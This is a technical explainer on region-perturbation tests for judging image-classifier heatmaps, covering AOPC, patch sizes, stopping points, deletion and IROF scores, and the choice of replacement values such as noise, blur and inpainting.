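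Samek and colleagues also measured how simple the heatmaps were. They reasoned that a good heatmap marks only the relevant parts, so its image file should compress well. In the 2015 version, LRP heatmaps averaged 154 to 155 kilobytes as PNG files, deconvolution 164 to 167 and sensitivity maps 177 to 183. The AOPC results put the three methods in the same order. However, a blank heatmap would compress best of all, so a small file doesn't show that a heatmap is faithful.

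### Cluttered scenes and half-trained networks

The heatmaps for ILSVRC2012 scored higher than those for the two scene collections and beat the random ordering by a much larger margin. Samek and colleagues attribute this to the ILSVRC2012 images showing more objects and less cluttered scenes. A cluttered scene contains evidence almost everywhere, so changing even a random patch is likely to destroy some of it.

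So a lower AOPC does not have to come from a worse heatmap. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two linear models, one with weights 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 and the other with weights 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. With all inputs at 1, both models output 1, and the correct relevances are the weights. Removing the inputs in the correct order, from the largest weight to the smallest, and averaging the drop over the four removals gives 0.75 for the first model and 0.90 for the second. A random order gives 0.625 on average for both. The perfect heatmap therefore scores 0.125 above random for the first model, where the evidence is spread out, and 0.275 above random for the second, where it is concentrated. Subtracting the score of a random ordering, as Samek and colleagues did, does not remove this difference between the models.

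The same problem affects their last experiment, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They computed the AOPC at different stages of training and found that it rose and fell with the network's performance. In their view, a well-trained network picks up the relevant structures in an image and so gives more meaningful heatmaps, while a poorly trained one relies on global image statistics. They suggested that the AOPC could help judge a network without labelled test images, at least among networks of the same design, but they called their result first evidence and left the question to future research.

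The correlation has simpler explanations. If $f$ is a probability, a barely trained network gives each of the ten classes about 10 per cent, so the output cannot drop by more than about 0.1, whatever the heatmap looks like. If $f$ is a raw score, doubling the weights of the last layer doubles every score and also the AOPC, although the ranking of the patches stays the same. Training tends to make outputs more confident, so the AOPC would probably rise even if the heatmaps did not improve. Edin and colleagues found in experiments with language models that the lowest and highest AOPC that any ordering can reach vary a good deal between models. The CIFAR-10 curves are therefore weak evidence that heatmaps improve with training. The comparison of LRP with the other two methods is more reliable, because it uses the same network and images for every method.

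### Whether the test favours LRP

Most of the researchers who designed region perturbation had also developed LRP, the method that scored best on the test. Samek and colleagues anticipated the suspicion that the test favored LRP. They replied that it assumes only that a good heatmap ranks pixels by their relevance to the classification, and that this assumption is independent of LRP's conservation rule.

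Their own results support this. Only the ranking counts, so a method doesn't score better because its relevances add up to the right total. The LRP setting with $\epsilon = 100$, which violates conservation most, did much better than the one with $\epsilon = 0.01$, which nearly satisfies it. *Analyzing Classifiers* reports something similar for Fisher vectors, where the rule with a constant of 100 gave the best heatmaps despite violating conservation.

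Samek and colleagues added that the setup slightly disfavoured LRP. They had designed LRP for classifiers with two classes, in which an output of 0 indicates the greatest uncertainty. In a network with many classes, the correct class only has to score highest, so the point of greatest uncertainty probably lies above 0. They could have retrained the networks to suit LRP but preferred to use other researchers' networks as they were. They did not estimate how much this affected LRP's results.

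A test could also favour a method for reasons other than conservation. Region perturbation measures what happens when existing evidence is removed, and LRP is designed to find that evidence. As Samek and colleagues say, sensitivity maps are designed for something else. Their low score shows that they are a poor guide to which patches to destroy. This is useful to know because people do use them that way, but it doesn't show that they fail at their own task.

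Sensitivity maps also lack signs, so a patch with strong evidence against the class can rank near the top. Removing it raises the output, as in the third row of the toy example. A fairer competitor would have been the derivative multiplied by the pixel value, which keeps its sign. On the digit network this product equalled LRP, but the match would not be exact on the two photograph networks because they also contain normalisation layers. Part of LRP's lead over sensitivity maps may come from the sign and the multiplication, and the comparison cannot separate these from the rest of the method.

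LRP's results also vary widely with its settings. In *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers*, Binder, Montavon and colleagues (2016) compared five settings on ImageNet and MIT Places photographs. A constant of 1, which the main experiment had not included, did best. On ImageNet, a constant of 100 was slightly better than 0.01 when they ignored the normalisation layers in computing relevance, but much worse when they approximated those layers more carefully. They also gave single pixels random colours in CIFAR-10 images, and the output fell fastest when they changed the most relevant pixels first and more slowly when they used a random order or started with the least relevant. These results come from largely the same group, so they extend the original finding but do not independently confirm it.

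LRP does not always win in later work. In *Learning how to explain neural networks*, Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017) used a test of the same form on a different network, with 100 steps and 9 by 9 patches filled with a mean colour. The random order did worst, and their own method, which learns from data what part of a unit's input carries the signal, did best. In *MambaLIFT*, the new method of the title beats MambaLRP, a version of LRP for a recent type of network. But in each of these papers, as in the 2015 study, the researchers had helped to develop the winning method and also chose the test settings. Such a win is less convincing when other reasonable settings might have changed the order.

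### What the two versions tested

The published experiments from the 2015 study are narrower than *Analyzing Classifiers* suggests. It describes the study as an investigation of different perturbation strategies, which raised the questions of how many pixels to exchange, how to group them and how best to replace them. The first version of the study uses only 9 by 9 patches of uniform noise, and mentions blurring only as something that $g$ could do. The journal version repeats the comparison with patches of 1, 3, 5 and 19 pixels a side, but describes no other replacement. The journal received that manuscript in June 2016, half a year after the description in *Analyzing Classifiers*. Samek and colleagues may have tried other strategies without publishing the results, but their published ranking of the three methods is based only on noise.

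## How many pixels to change, and in what groups

In the photograph experiment, Samek and colleagues overwrote one 9 by 9 patch per step and stopped after 100 steps, when 15.7 per cent of the image had changed. The number of pixels changed per step (81), their grouping into squares, and the final share of the image changed are separate settings, though they are easy to confuse. An experimenter could change only the grouping by overwriting 81 scattered pixels per step, or only the step size by overwriting two patches per step for 50 steps.

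### Patches from 1 to 19 pixels a side

In the appendix to the 2017 version, Samek and colleagues repeated their comparison with patches of 1, 3, 5 and 19 pixels a side. LRP had the highest AOPC at every size, and a stabilising constant of 1 worked better than much larger or smaller ones. Second place depended on the patch size, with deconvolution beating sensitivity maps at 9 and 19 pixels but not at the smaller sizes.

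Samek and colleagues attribute this to the networks' filters, which are 11 pixels wide. Deconvolution heatmaps contain many spots that look like pictures of the filters. A patch about as large as a filter therefore gets a score close to the whole filter's, and overwriting the patch destroys what the filter detected. But changing a single pixel hardly affects the filter's response. They argue that LRP does well at all sizes because it marks the relevant pixels themselves. These often trace the object's outline, so even small changes there destroy its shape.

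An 11 by 11 filter covers 121 positions. A 5 by 5 patch can overwrite at most 21 per cent of them and a 9 by 9 patch 67 per cent, and the ranking changes between these two sizes. However, larger patches also change more of the image in total, because the 100-step limit presumably applied to all sizes. Samek and colleagues give that limit for the main experiment and no other limit for the appendix.

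| Patch side | Whole patches in the image | Pixels per step | Image changed in 100 steps | Largest share of a filter covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,529 | 1 | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| 3 | 5,625 | 9 | 1.7% | 7% |
| 5 | 2,025 | 25 | 4.9% | 21% |
| 9 | 625 | 81 | 15.7% | 67% |
| 19 | 121 | 361 | 70.1% | 100% |

Deconvolution may have overtaken sensitivity maps because the larger patches matched the filters, or simply because more of the picture was gone. Comparing the curves where the same share of the picture has been changed would help to decide. For example, 31 patches of 9 by 9 pixels cover about the same area as 100 patches of 5 by 5. If deconvolution was already ahead after 31 of the larger patches, the amount changed could not be the reason. Samek and colleagues do not discuss this comparison. A cleaner experiment would change 81 pixels per step in every condition, as one 9 by 9 patch,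 nine 3 by 3 patches or 81 single pixels, without increasing the number of network runs.

The results at the two ends of the table are also hard to interpret. With single pixels, the test covers only the 100 highest-ranked of 51,529 pixels. With 19 by 19 patches, it changes 100 of the 121 whole patches, or about 70 per cent of the image, whatever the heatmap looks like. In the appendix, Samek and colleagues left out the random ordering to save computing time and plotted the results relative to a sensitivity map, so we can't tell from it whether either of the weaker methods beats chance when the patches are small.

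Patch size also determines how much detail the test can check. If a patch's score is the sum of its pixels' relevances, moving relevance around inside the patch doesn't change the order in which patches are flipped. A Grad-CAM heatmap with 14 by 14 cells on a 224-pixel image has cells 16 pixels wide, so its coarseness has little effect on its result in a test with patches of that size. In a test with single pixels, a method that finds the right pixels inside each cell could score better.

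### Where the test stops

When two perturbation curves cross, the share of pixels changed before the test stops can reverse the heatmaps' ranking. For example, if changing pixels in heatmap A's order makes the output fall quickly and then level off, while heatmap B's order lowers it more slowly at first but eventually removes almost all of it, A can rank higher when the test stops early and B when it stops late.

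| Number of changes | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output with A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Output with B | 1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| AOPC of A if the test stops here | 0 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.413 | 0.454 |
| AOPC of B if the test stops here | 0 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.438 | 0.54 |

A scores better if the test stops after one change, and B scores better if it stops after four. B's output is already lower after two changes, but its AOPC doesn't exceed A's until the third, because the average still includes the first change, when A's output was lower.

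The step size can reverse the ranking even if the heatmaps, the changed pixels and the stopping point stay the same. Suppose the experimenter makes two changes at a time, so the first new output comes after change 2. If the test stops there, A's drops are 0 and 0.55, which gives an AOPC of 0.275, and B's are 0 and 0.6, which gives 0.30. B scores higher, although with single changes A scored higher at the same point, by 0.35 to 0.30.

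*Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, a review by Samek and colleagues, reports a curve like A's. They compared a smoothed version of integrated gradients with LRP and with occlusion, which scores a region by covering it and measuring the drop in output. They tested all three on two ImageNet networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, and used simple inpainting to fill removed pixels from their surroundings. All three did much better than a random order. Integrated gradients made the output fall by far the fastest at first, but then its curve levelled off.

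Samek and colleagues explain that integrated gradients picks the pixels to which the network is most sensitive without finding the whole relevant pattern. In their example, a photograph of a Greater Swiss Mountain dog, changing 10 per cent of the pixels removes most of the network's score for the dog, but the dog looks almost intact. They call this an adversarial example, an image whose visible content clearly disagrees with the network's output. They report that flipping with LRP and occlusion removed features steadily until the evidence for the class had disappeared.

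The early lead of integrated gradients does tell us something about the network, since those pixels control its output, but it is less useful to someone who wants to know what the network recognised as a dog. A test that stops early favours heatmaps that find a few sensitive pixels, while a longer test favours heatmaps that find the whole pattern. The explanation is plausible but not well tested, because the evidence for it is the shape of the curves and one enlarged example.

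The shape of the groups may also have contributed to the early lead. The algorithm in the review removes one pixel at a time, so each heatmap determines whether the removed pixels lie together or apart. Integrated gradients gives very fine, noisy heatmaps, which scatter the changes. The occlusion heatmaps were made by moving a 32 by 32 pixel square 16 pixels at a time, so the changes form blocks. The methods therefore differed in the kind of damage they caused as well as its location. Repeating the test with fixed patches would show how much of the early lead depends on scattered changes.

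*End-to-end Feature Alignment* (2026) also reports that the ranking of methods changes as more pixels are removed, here measured by classification accuracy. Two methods that mask parts of the image did better than the paper's own heatmaps when few pixels were removed. The methods were about level at 40 to 60 per cent, and beyond 60 per cent the paper's heatmaps did better than one of the two. The paper describes removing the most salient pixels, but it counts rising accuracy as a success, which makes sense only if the least relevant pixels are removed first.

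The stopping point can also depend on the heatmap or the network. A catalogue of such tests by DFKI, a German research centre for AI, includes removing pixels until they account for a set share of the total relevance, and counting how many pixels it takes to change the predicted class. Stopping at a set share of relevance can make comparisons between heatmaps unfair. If one heatmap has half its relevance in 500 pixels and another has it spread over 10,000, a test that stops at half removes 20 times as many pixels for the second. Counting pixels until the class changes avoids this problem, but doesn't measure what happens afterwards.

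### The cost in network runs

Every point on a perturbation curve takes one run of the network. Flipping an MNIST digit pixel by pixel takes 784 runs, while a 227 by 227 photograph takes 51,529 for each heatmap. The 5,040 photographs in one of Samek and colleagues' test sets would take about 260 million runs, or 2.6 billion with ten repeats of the random noise. At the speed of their 100-step test, flipping every pixel would have taken more than a year.

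Computing has become cheaper since then. In *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality* (2024), Pihlgren and Främling used close to a billion network runs to compare more than 300 ways of making heatmaps on 1,000 images. Most of these runs went into making the heatmaps, some of which took 8,000 runs each. To test each heatmap, they recorded the output at only ten equally spaced points from 0 to 100 per cent, in both orders. This takes about 20 runs each time, or around 6 million for all the heatmaps. They could have used much finer steps without adding much to the total number of runs.

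### Fixed shares of the image

A common way to limit computation is to remove a fixed number of pixels at each step. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced a test of this form called "deletion". It sets the next $N$ pixels in the ranking to zero, runs the network, and repeats this until the whole image is blank. The score is the area under the class probability curve, so lower is better. An image with $H \times W$ pixels needs about $HW/N$ steps. *RISE* leaves $N$ as a setting and does not give the value used.

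The RISE paper's main contribution is a heatmap method of the same name, which covers random parts of an image and averages the masks, weighting each by the resulting class probability. Petsiuk and colleagues were concerned about adversarial effects from masking pixels independently, so they made smooth masks by enlarging coarse random grids of 7 by 7 cells. Their deletion test lacks this protection because it removes individual pixels in ranked order. The test will tend to remove connected areas if the heatmap is smooth, like RISE's, and scattered dots if it is noisy.

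On ResNet-50, RISE had a deletion score of 0.108 and Grad-CAM 0.123. A curve that stayed at 1 until 10.8 per cent of the pixels were gone and then dropped to 0 would also score 0.108. With scores this low, the probability is close to zero for most of the test. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) also notes that the first steps largely determine the deletion score. The least relevant pixels therefore have little influence on the score even when the test runs to the end, unless a curve stalls well above zero, as in the earlier example.

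Coarse steps can miss this early part. Suppose the probability falls in a straight line from 1 to 0 over the first 5 per cent of pixels changed with one heatmap, and over the first 10 per cent with another. The true areas under the curves are 0.025 and 0.05. With steps of 10 per cent, both tests record 1 at the start and 0 from then on, so joining the points with straight lines gives an area of 0.05 for both. Steps of 1 per cent would give the correct areas.

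The *Deletion* test in Xplique, a software toolkit for heatmaps, changes the whole image in ten steps by default. On a 224 by 224 photograph, each step changes about 5,000 pixels. The toolkit's documentation warns that the number of steps and the share of the image changed by the end "may drastically change the score". It recommends more steps for inputs with many features, and suggests that stopping before the whole image is changed can make the score more relevant, because the order of unimportant features may not matter.

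### Removing segments

Squares cut across whatever is in the picture. Rieger and Hansen (2020), in *IROF*, use segments that follow the image instead. Their argument is that neighbouring pixels carry much the same information, so losing one of them does not remove the feature and should hardly affect the output. They divide each image with SLIC, an algorithm that groups nearby pixels of similar colour, and rank the segments by their mean relevance. They then replace the segments one after another with the mean colour of the data set. Let $q_n(l)$ be the network's output for image $n$ after the $l$ most relevant segments are gone, divided by its output for the untouched image. The score is

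$$\text{IROF} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \text{AOC}(q_n)$$

AOC is the area over the curve, measured from no segments replaced to all segments replaced, and $N$ here is the number of images. Dividing by the original output makes every curve start at 1, so images with a high original output do not dominate the average.

Rieger and Hansen used about 300 segments per image, a number they chose ad hoc. On a 224 by 224 image, a segment averages about 167 pixels, roughly the area of a 13 by 13 patch. A complete curve takes about 300 runs of the network, instead of 50,176 when changing one pixel at a time. They also estimated that ROAR, a test that retrains the network on changed images, would take 241 days on eight graphics processors for all their heatmap methods.

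One experiment compared segments with other groups of pixels by measuring how confidently a test using each could tell a heatmap from a random choice. It held the amount changed at about 10 per cent, which the 2017 appendix had not done. The p-value is smaller when chance is a less likely explanation. For sensitivity maps on forty images, it was 0.0000036 for segments filled with the mean colour, 0.009 for square patches, and 0.04 for single pixels filled with the mean colour.

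With black as the replacement colour, the p-values were 0.12 for segments and 0.06 for single pixels. Neither is below the usual threshold of 0.05, although Rieger and Hansen write that all the p-values are. So segments had a clear advantage only with the mean colour. In another test, on fifty images with Grad-CAM heatmaps, segments did better than single pixels with both colours.

A small p-value shows that a test needs few images to separate a heatmap from chance, but not that it ranks good heatmaps correctly. As a check, Rieger and Hansen included a "heatmap" made by an edge detector with no access to the network. On the Inception network, a random order scored 60.3, the edge detector 71.5, sensitivity maps 76.2 and Grad-CAM 78.7. The edge detector therefore achieved more than half of Grad-CAM's lead over chance. On a network that classifies skin diseases, the edge detector scored 30.3,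 beating sensitivity maps (25.7) and integrated gradients (29.2).

Changing segments can also favor different methods than changing single pixels. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) points out that a method that finds the few most damaging pixels may do well in the deletion test and badly in IROF, while the reverse may be true of a method that finds the right regions. Grad-CAM's results fit this, since its heatmaps are coarse but it has the highest IROF score on four of the five ImageNet networks in Rieger and Hansen's table.

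IROF also depends on the algorithm that draws the segments. Rieger and Hansen got similar results with a second algorithm in preliminary experiments, but said a more thorough study was needed. They also noted that the method requires meaningful segments, which natural photographs have but text and EEG recordings do not.

### Settings in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have not agreed on when to stop changing pixels. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) found that tests typically cover the whole image, but some studies stop at 3.6, 30 or 50 per cent. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), Abbaspour Onari, Magister and colleagues define their score over the first $m$ features changed, where $m$ can be any number up to the total in the image.

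Several papers from 2026 use steps of 1 per cent or less. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) goes from 0 to 100 per cent of the pixels in 100 steps. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia, 2026) does the same on images of 224 by 224 pixels. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) tests vision transformers, which cut the image into patches before processing it. It removes the 196 patches one by one. Using the network's own patches is similar to matching the patch size to the filters. *What Pixels Are Enough?* removes the least relevant pixels first. It uses 128 evenly spaced levels and also reports results at fixed shares of 10 and 20 per cent.

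| Paper | Group | Image changed per step | Final share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* | Pixels in order of rank | 1% | 100% |
| Danese and colleagues, 224-pixel images | Pixels in order of rank | 1% (502 pixels) | 100% |
| *What Helps—and What Hurts* | The network's own patches | 0.5% | 100% |
| *What Pixels Are Enough?* | Pixels in order of rank | About 0.7% | 90% |

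These settings are much finer than ten steps, but a fixed percentage becomes coarse again on large images. Danese and colleagues work with images of up to 8,192 by 8,192 pixels, where 1 per cent is about 671,000 pixels. In their artificial test images, the network has to detect a checkerboard square at most 256 pixels wide, which takes up at most 0.1 per cent of the largest images. The first step could remove the whole square, so the test could not distinguish a heatmap that ranked the square first from one that placed it anywhere in the top 1 per cent. Danese and colleagues therefore space the steps logarithmically on large images, with very small steps at the start and larger ones later.

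Logarithmic steps keep the number of runs low without losing the early part of the curve. If the score averages over steps, they also give the first pixels much more weight, so the score is not comparable with one from evenly spaced steps. For whole microscope slides of 1 to 5.5 billion pixels, the main results table in Danese and colleagues' paper reports how well the heatmaps agree with tumour regions outlined by experts, and includes no deletion score.

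## What to put in place of a removed pixel

An image classifier cannot take a picture with pixels missing. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations*, contrast this with text, where many models accept inputs of any length, so an experimenter can delete a word. Every removed pixel needs a new value, which the network processes like any other part of the picture.

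The tests on MNIST digits inverted the value of each removed pixel. On a scale from 0 to 255, inversion turns a value $x$ into $255 - x$, so a mid-grey of 120 becomes 135, which looks almost the same. Inversion also leaves edges in place. If two neighbouring pixels have values of 100 and 160, their inverted values are 155 and 95, so the difference is still 60 but in the opposite direction. Inverting a whole region of a photograph produces something like a photographic negative, in which a person can still make out a face or a car.

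### Every replacement value has its own correct ranking

For a linear score $f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i$, replacing $x_i$ with a value $c$ changes the score by

$$-w_i\,(x_i - c)$$

The drop in the score is therefore $w_i(x_i - c)$, which is the relevance a heatmap should give the pixel if the test replaces the pixel's value with $c$. The weight comes from the classifier and $x_i$ from the image, but the experimenter chooses $c$. Inversion on the digits was the special case $c = -x_i$, where the drop is $2 w_i x_i$.

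Some heatmap methods also contain a value like $c$. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* notes that, for a linear classifier, integrated gradients gives each pixel the relevance $w_i x_i$ with a baseline of zero, and $w_i(x_i - \bar{x}_i)$ with any other baseline $\bar{x}$. So a heatmap made with a black baseline is exactly right for a test that paints pixels black, but can be wrong for one that paints them white.

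Suppose three pixels have values on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The black pixel has a weight of −2, the mid-grey pixel 3 and the white pixel 4, so the score, which is their weighted sum, is 5.5. The black pixel's negative weight means that brightness there would count against the class, so its darkness is evidence for the class, as the dark pupil of an eye might be.

| Replacement | Drop from the black pixel | Drop from the grey pixel | Drop from the white pixel | Correct order |
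|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black ($c = 0$) | 0 | 1.5 | 4 | White, grey, black |
| Mid-grey ($c = 0.5$) | 1 | 0 | 2 | White, black, grey |
| White ($c = 1$) | 2 | −1.5 | 0 | Black, white, grey |

The black pixel looks irrelevant when the replacement is black, because its value doesn't change, but it is the most relevant of the three when the replacement is white.

A heatmap that orders pixels correctly for one replacement colour can score worse than a random order when tested with another. Suppose the order is correct for black, but the experimenter paints the pixels white. Painting the white pixel first changes nothing, painting the grey one next raises the score to 7, and painting the black one last lowers it to 5. The AOPC over these three steps is −0.25, compared with an average of 0.25 for random orders and 1.125 for the order that is correct for white.

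Many replacements are random or depend on the image, so $c$ varies. For a linear score, only the average value written into the pixel affects the average drop.

| Replacement | Average value written into the pixel |
|---|---|
| Uniform noise | Mid-grey |
| Colours drawn from the same image | The image's mean colour |
| Patches from other images | The mean colour of those images |
| Blur | A weighted average of the pixel and its surroundings |
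| Inpainting | A prediction from the pixels that remain |

For a linear classifier with pixel values from 0 to 1, inverting pixel $i$ lowers the score by $2w_i(x_i - 0.5)$, twice the drop from painting it mid-grey. Inversion, mid-grey and noise averaged over many repeats therefore have the same correct ranking of pixels. If the best heatmap for a real network depends on which of these replacements is used, the network's nonlinearity must be responsible.

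Blur and inpainting instead test what a pixel adds to what its surroundings already contain. For example, a pixel in the middle of a clear blue sky gets nearly its old value back, so its relevance is close to zero whatever its weight.

*MambaLIFT* shows how much the choice of baseline matters in a deep network. The heatmap method of the same name explains the difference between the network's output for a photograph and its output for a reference image, which serves as the baseline. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the heatmaps made with a mean-colour reference had a rank correlation of only 0.11 with those made with a black reference, 0.22 with white, 0.26 with a noise image and 0.30 with a strongly blurred version of the photograph. Yet the three blank images had almost the same average class score. On average, the photograph scored 8.94 higher than the mean-colour image, 8.93 higher than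 the black one and 8.98 higher than the white one.

The linear argument explains why the replacement matters, but it does not predict which heatmap will score best on a deep network. If it carried over fully, a heatmap made with a mean-colour reference would do best when the test paints pixels in the mean colour. In the calibration experiments in *MambaLIFT*, that reference did worst of the three tested. Integrated gradients scored 0.32 with a mean-colour reference, 2.11 with a blurred one and 2.52 with noise, where higher is better. The simplest version of the paper's own method scored 2.05, 2.76 and 2.79. One possible reason is that the test ranks pixels by absolute relevance, which discards the sign that the linear argument needs. The noise results also come from averaging four heatmaps, which may make them smoother, but the blurred reference was a single image and did nearly as well with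 the paper's own method.

### Black, grey and mean colour

Black is the simplest replacement, but it barely changes a black cat, and on a snowfield it adds a dark square with sharp edges. Setting pixels to zero is also ambiguous, because the data set's mean colour is usually subtracted from an image before the network receives it. A pixel set to zero before the subtraction is black, while one set to zero afterwards has the mean colour, as in *MambaLIFT*.

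Mid-grey is a compromise because it changes a pixel's value by at most 128, while black can change it by up to 255. But mid-grey leaves a road of the same grey unchanged. A data set's mean colour has much the same effect, because the average over many varied photographs is also a dull grey.

"Mean colour" can refer to the mean of the data set, the photograph or the segment being covered. Sokol and Flach found that filling each segment with its own mean hides much less than using a single colour for all segments. They were examining LIME, a heatmap method that covers segments of an image and by default fills each with its own mean colour. They divided 100 ImageNet photographs into 5 to 40 segments and covered more and more of them, choosing the segments at random and repeating each step 20 times. They compared eight fills: black, white, red, green, blue, pink, a random colour for each segment,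 and each segment's mean. For each fill, they measured the squared change in the probability of the class that the Inception v3 network had originally ranked first.

Of the eight fills, the segment mean changed the probability least. The other seven gave similar results, and the gap between them and the segment mean widened as the segments became smaller. For one photograph, the network's probability for "Eskimo dog" was 83 per cent. Covering all but one segment reduced it to 77 per cent with segment means and to 9 per cent with black.

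Sokol and Flach explain that filling a segment of nearly uniform colour with its own mean colour hardly changes it. Neighbouring segments also get slightly different colours, so outlines survive and the picture becomes a coarse mosaic that the network can still classify. Even when the picture was divided into 40 segments, each covered about 1,600 pixels. The effect would be stronger in a test that changes smaller groups of pixels, and a single pixel would not change at all, because its mean is its old value. Sokol and Flach advise against filling segments with their own mean colour, but this advice does not apply to Rieger and Hansen's IROF test, which uses the mean colour of the data set.

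The experiment chose segments at random rather than by heatmap, so it measured how strongly each fill disturbs the output, not how well a test with that fill ranks heatmaps. Black may have lowered the probability of "Eskimo dog" partly because an almost entirely black picture is unlike anything in the training data. The averages can also hide effects on single classes. For example, pink worked about as well as black on average, but it would be a poor fill for removing a flamingo. Sokol and Flach point out that using any fixed colour assumes that no class favours that colour.

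### Noise and borrowed pixels

Unlike a flat grey patch, uniform noise contains edges, which activate edge detectors in the network. For example, a unit might detect an edge between two neighbouring pixels by computing $\max(0, x_1 - x_2)$. Its output is 0 on a patch of any single colour, but averages 42.5 on uniform noise between 0 and 255, the same as for a real step of 42.5 grey levels. Repeating the test with fresh noise and averaging the results does not remove this effect, because every repeat contains edges.

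A milder form of noise takes each new pixel from a random position in the same photograph. This keeps the photograph's palette, so a night scene does not fill with bright pink and green dots. It also keeps any evidence the colours provide. If an orange fills most of the frame, most of the replacement pixels will be orange too, and a network that recognises oranges by colour will lose little of the evidence it uses.

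Copying whole patches from other photographs preserves natural texture inside each patch, although the borders are still sharp. But these patches contain evidence of their own. A patch with a wheel may raise the score for "car", and even a plain patch is not always neutral. The heatmaps of Bach and colleagues in *Analyzing Classifiers* show that one classifier used grass as evidence for "sheep". Averaging over many donor photographs reduces the problem but multiplies the computation. With 20 donors per step, a 100-step curve takes 2,000 runs of the network for each heatmap. Sokol and Flach consider covering a segment with a different object, a related method, to be one of the most meaningful ways to remove the segment. But this mostly works when the segment is a complete object, which makes it hard to automate.

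### Blur

Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood. In a Gaussian blur, the weights fall off with distance at a rate set by the width $\sigma$, measured in pixels. Fine detail such as fur or lettering disappears, while colours and coarse shapes remain. If the experimenter blurs the original photograph and fills the removed regions from the blurred copy, the fill contains information from the pixels it is supposed to replace.

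On images of 224 by 224 pixels, a narrow blur leaves much of the evidence in place. In *MambaLIFT*, replacing a whole photograph with the mean colour lowered the class score by 8.94 on average, while a blur with $\sigma = 5$ lowered it by only 5.28, or 59 per cent as much. The drop rose to 87 per cent of the mean-colour figure with $\sigma = 10$ and 95 per cent with $\sigma = 20$.

A blurred background can also help a network recognise what is left of the picture. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (July 2026) presents SEAMS, a method that searches for a small set of pixels sufficient to preserve the network's output. The paper kept these pixels in ten photographs and filled the rest with either neutral grey or a strong blur. The average probability of the class was 0.68 with grey and 0.93 with blur. For a photograph of a coucal, a kind of bird, it was 0.26 with grey and 1.00 with blur. For a carousel,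 it was 0.97 with both.

SEAMS had searched for these pixels using blurred fills, so it had not selected them to work with grey. The paper treats the gap between the blurred and grey results as a measure of how much the selected pixels depend on the coarse context that blur preserves. For the coucal, whether the selected pixels count as sufficient depends on the fill. Running the network on the fully blurred photograph would show how much of the 1.00 comes from the blur.

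### Replacing descriptors instead of pixels

*Analyzing Classifiers* was an early attempt to avoid the problem. Bach and colleagues distrusted random colours because they create edges, and blur because a blurred area can look like something else, such as water. Their heatmaps show that the classifier they tested recognised boats mainly by the water below them, so blurring a boat could make it look like water and strengthen the prediction.

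That classifier uses Fisher vectors. It computes descriptors at many overlapping positions and scales in an image. Each descriptor is a list of numbers that summarises a small area, for example by the directions of its edges. A Gaussian mixture model describes the descriptors in the training data as a set of overlapping clusters. The classifier uses this model to convert each descriptor $l$ into a longer vector $\Psi(l)$ that records how $l$ deviates from the clusters. It then averages these vectors over all descriptors in the image, rescales the result and computes a linear score for each class.

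Changing individual pixels suits this classifier poorly because each pixel lies inside many descriptors. The program has to recompute all of them, even though one pixel hardly alters any of them. The most relevant pixels also tend to be next to each other, so the program would recompute the same descriptors repeatedly.

Bach and colleagues therefore replaced the descriptors themselves. The mixture model can generate new descriptors as well as describe existing ones, so they drew each replacement from it. Since the image's vector $x$ is an average over its $|L|$ descriptors, exchanging one takes a single addition and subtraction:

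$$x \leftarrow x + \frac{1}{|L|}\Big(\Psi(l_{\text{new}}) - \Psi(l_{\text{old}})\Big)$$

They ranked the descriptors by relevance and replaced the first 10,000 in batches of 100, which gave 100 points on each curve. They did this for all 5,774 correct detections in the test images of PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of photographs with 20 classes of objects. They repeated each test five times to even out the random draws, which produced 28,870 curves. They measured the average drop in the score and counted how often it changed sign, meaning that the classifier no longer detected the object. LRP relevances gave a better ordering than chance.

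The test replaced 10,000 descriptors in each image. Images had about 69,000 descriptors on average, so this was 14.5 per cent of the average, close to the 15.7 per cent of pixels replaced in the 2015 photograph experiment. But the number of descriptors ranged from about 15,000 to 100,000, so the share replaced ranged from two thirds in the images with the fewest descriptors to a tenth in those with the most.

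The method avoids both objections. Exchanging descriptors paints no patch that could resemble water and creates no edges, and each new descriptor is typical of real images. It also needs no extra model, because the mixture model is already part of the classifier. However, Bach and colleagues had to assume that the descriptors are independent. In a real photograph, neighbouring descriptors overlap and share pixels, so after a few thousand exchanges the resulting set may not correspond to any possible picture. The classifier's score does not show this, because the classifier only uses the average.

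The early layers of a network that reads pixels also describe small areas, but they keep the position of each description instead of treating the descriptions as an unordered set. Later layers combine neighbouring descriptions into larger shapes. A replacement that was typical on its own but did not fit its neighbours would create the same kind of break inside the network as a foreign patch does in a picture. Choosing a replacement that fits its surroundings requires a model of how neighbouring parts of an image fit together. The study also tested the ranking of descriptors rather than pixels, so it did not test the step that produced the pixel heatmap, which spread each descriptor's relevance evenly over the pixels it covers.

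### Inpainting

Inpainting fills a hole in a picture with content that fits its surroundings. Telea's algorithm (2004), a common classical method, fills the hole layer by layer from the edge inwards. *Numerical analysis of shell-based geometric image inpainting algorithms and their semi-implicit extension* (2017) explains that the algorithm estimates each missing pixel from nearby pixels that already have values. It continues the local gradient at each of these pixels in a straight line to the missing one, then takes a weighted average of the results. For example, if brightness rises by 10 per pixel towards the hole and the last known pixel is 110, the estimate from that pixel for the next one is 120.

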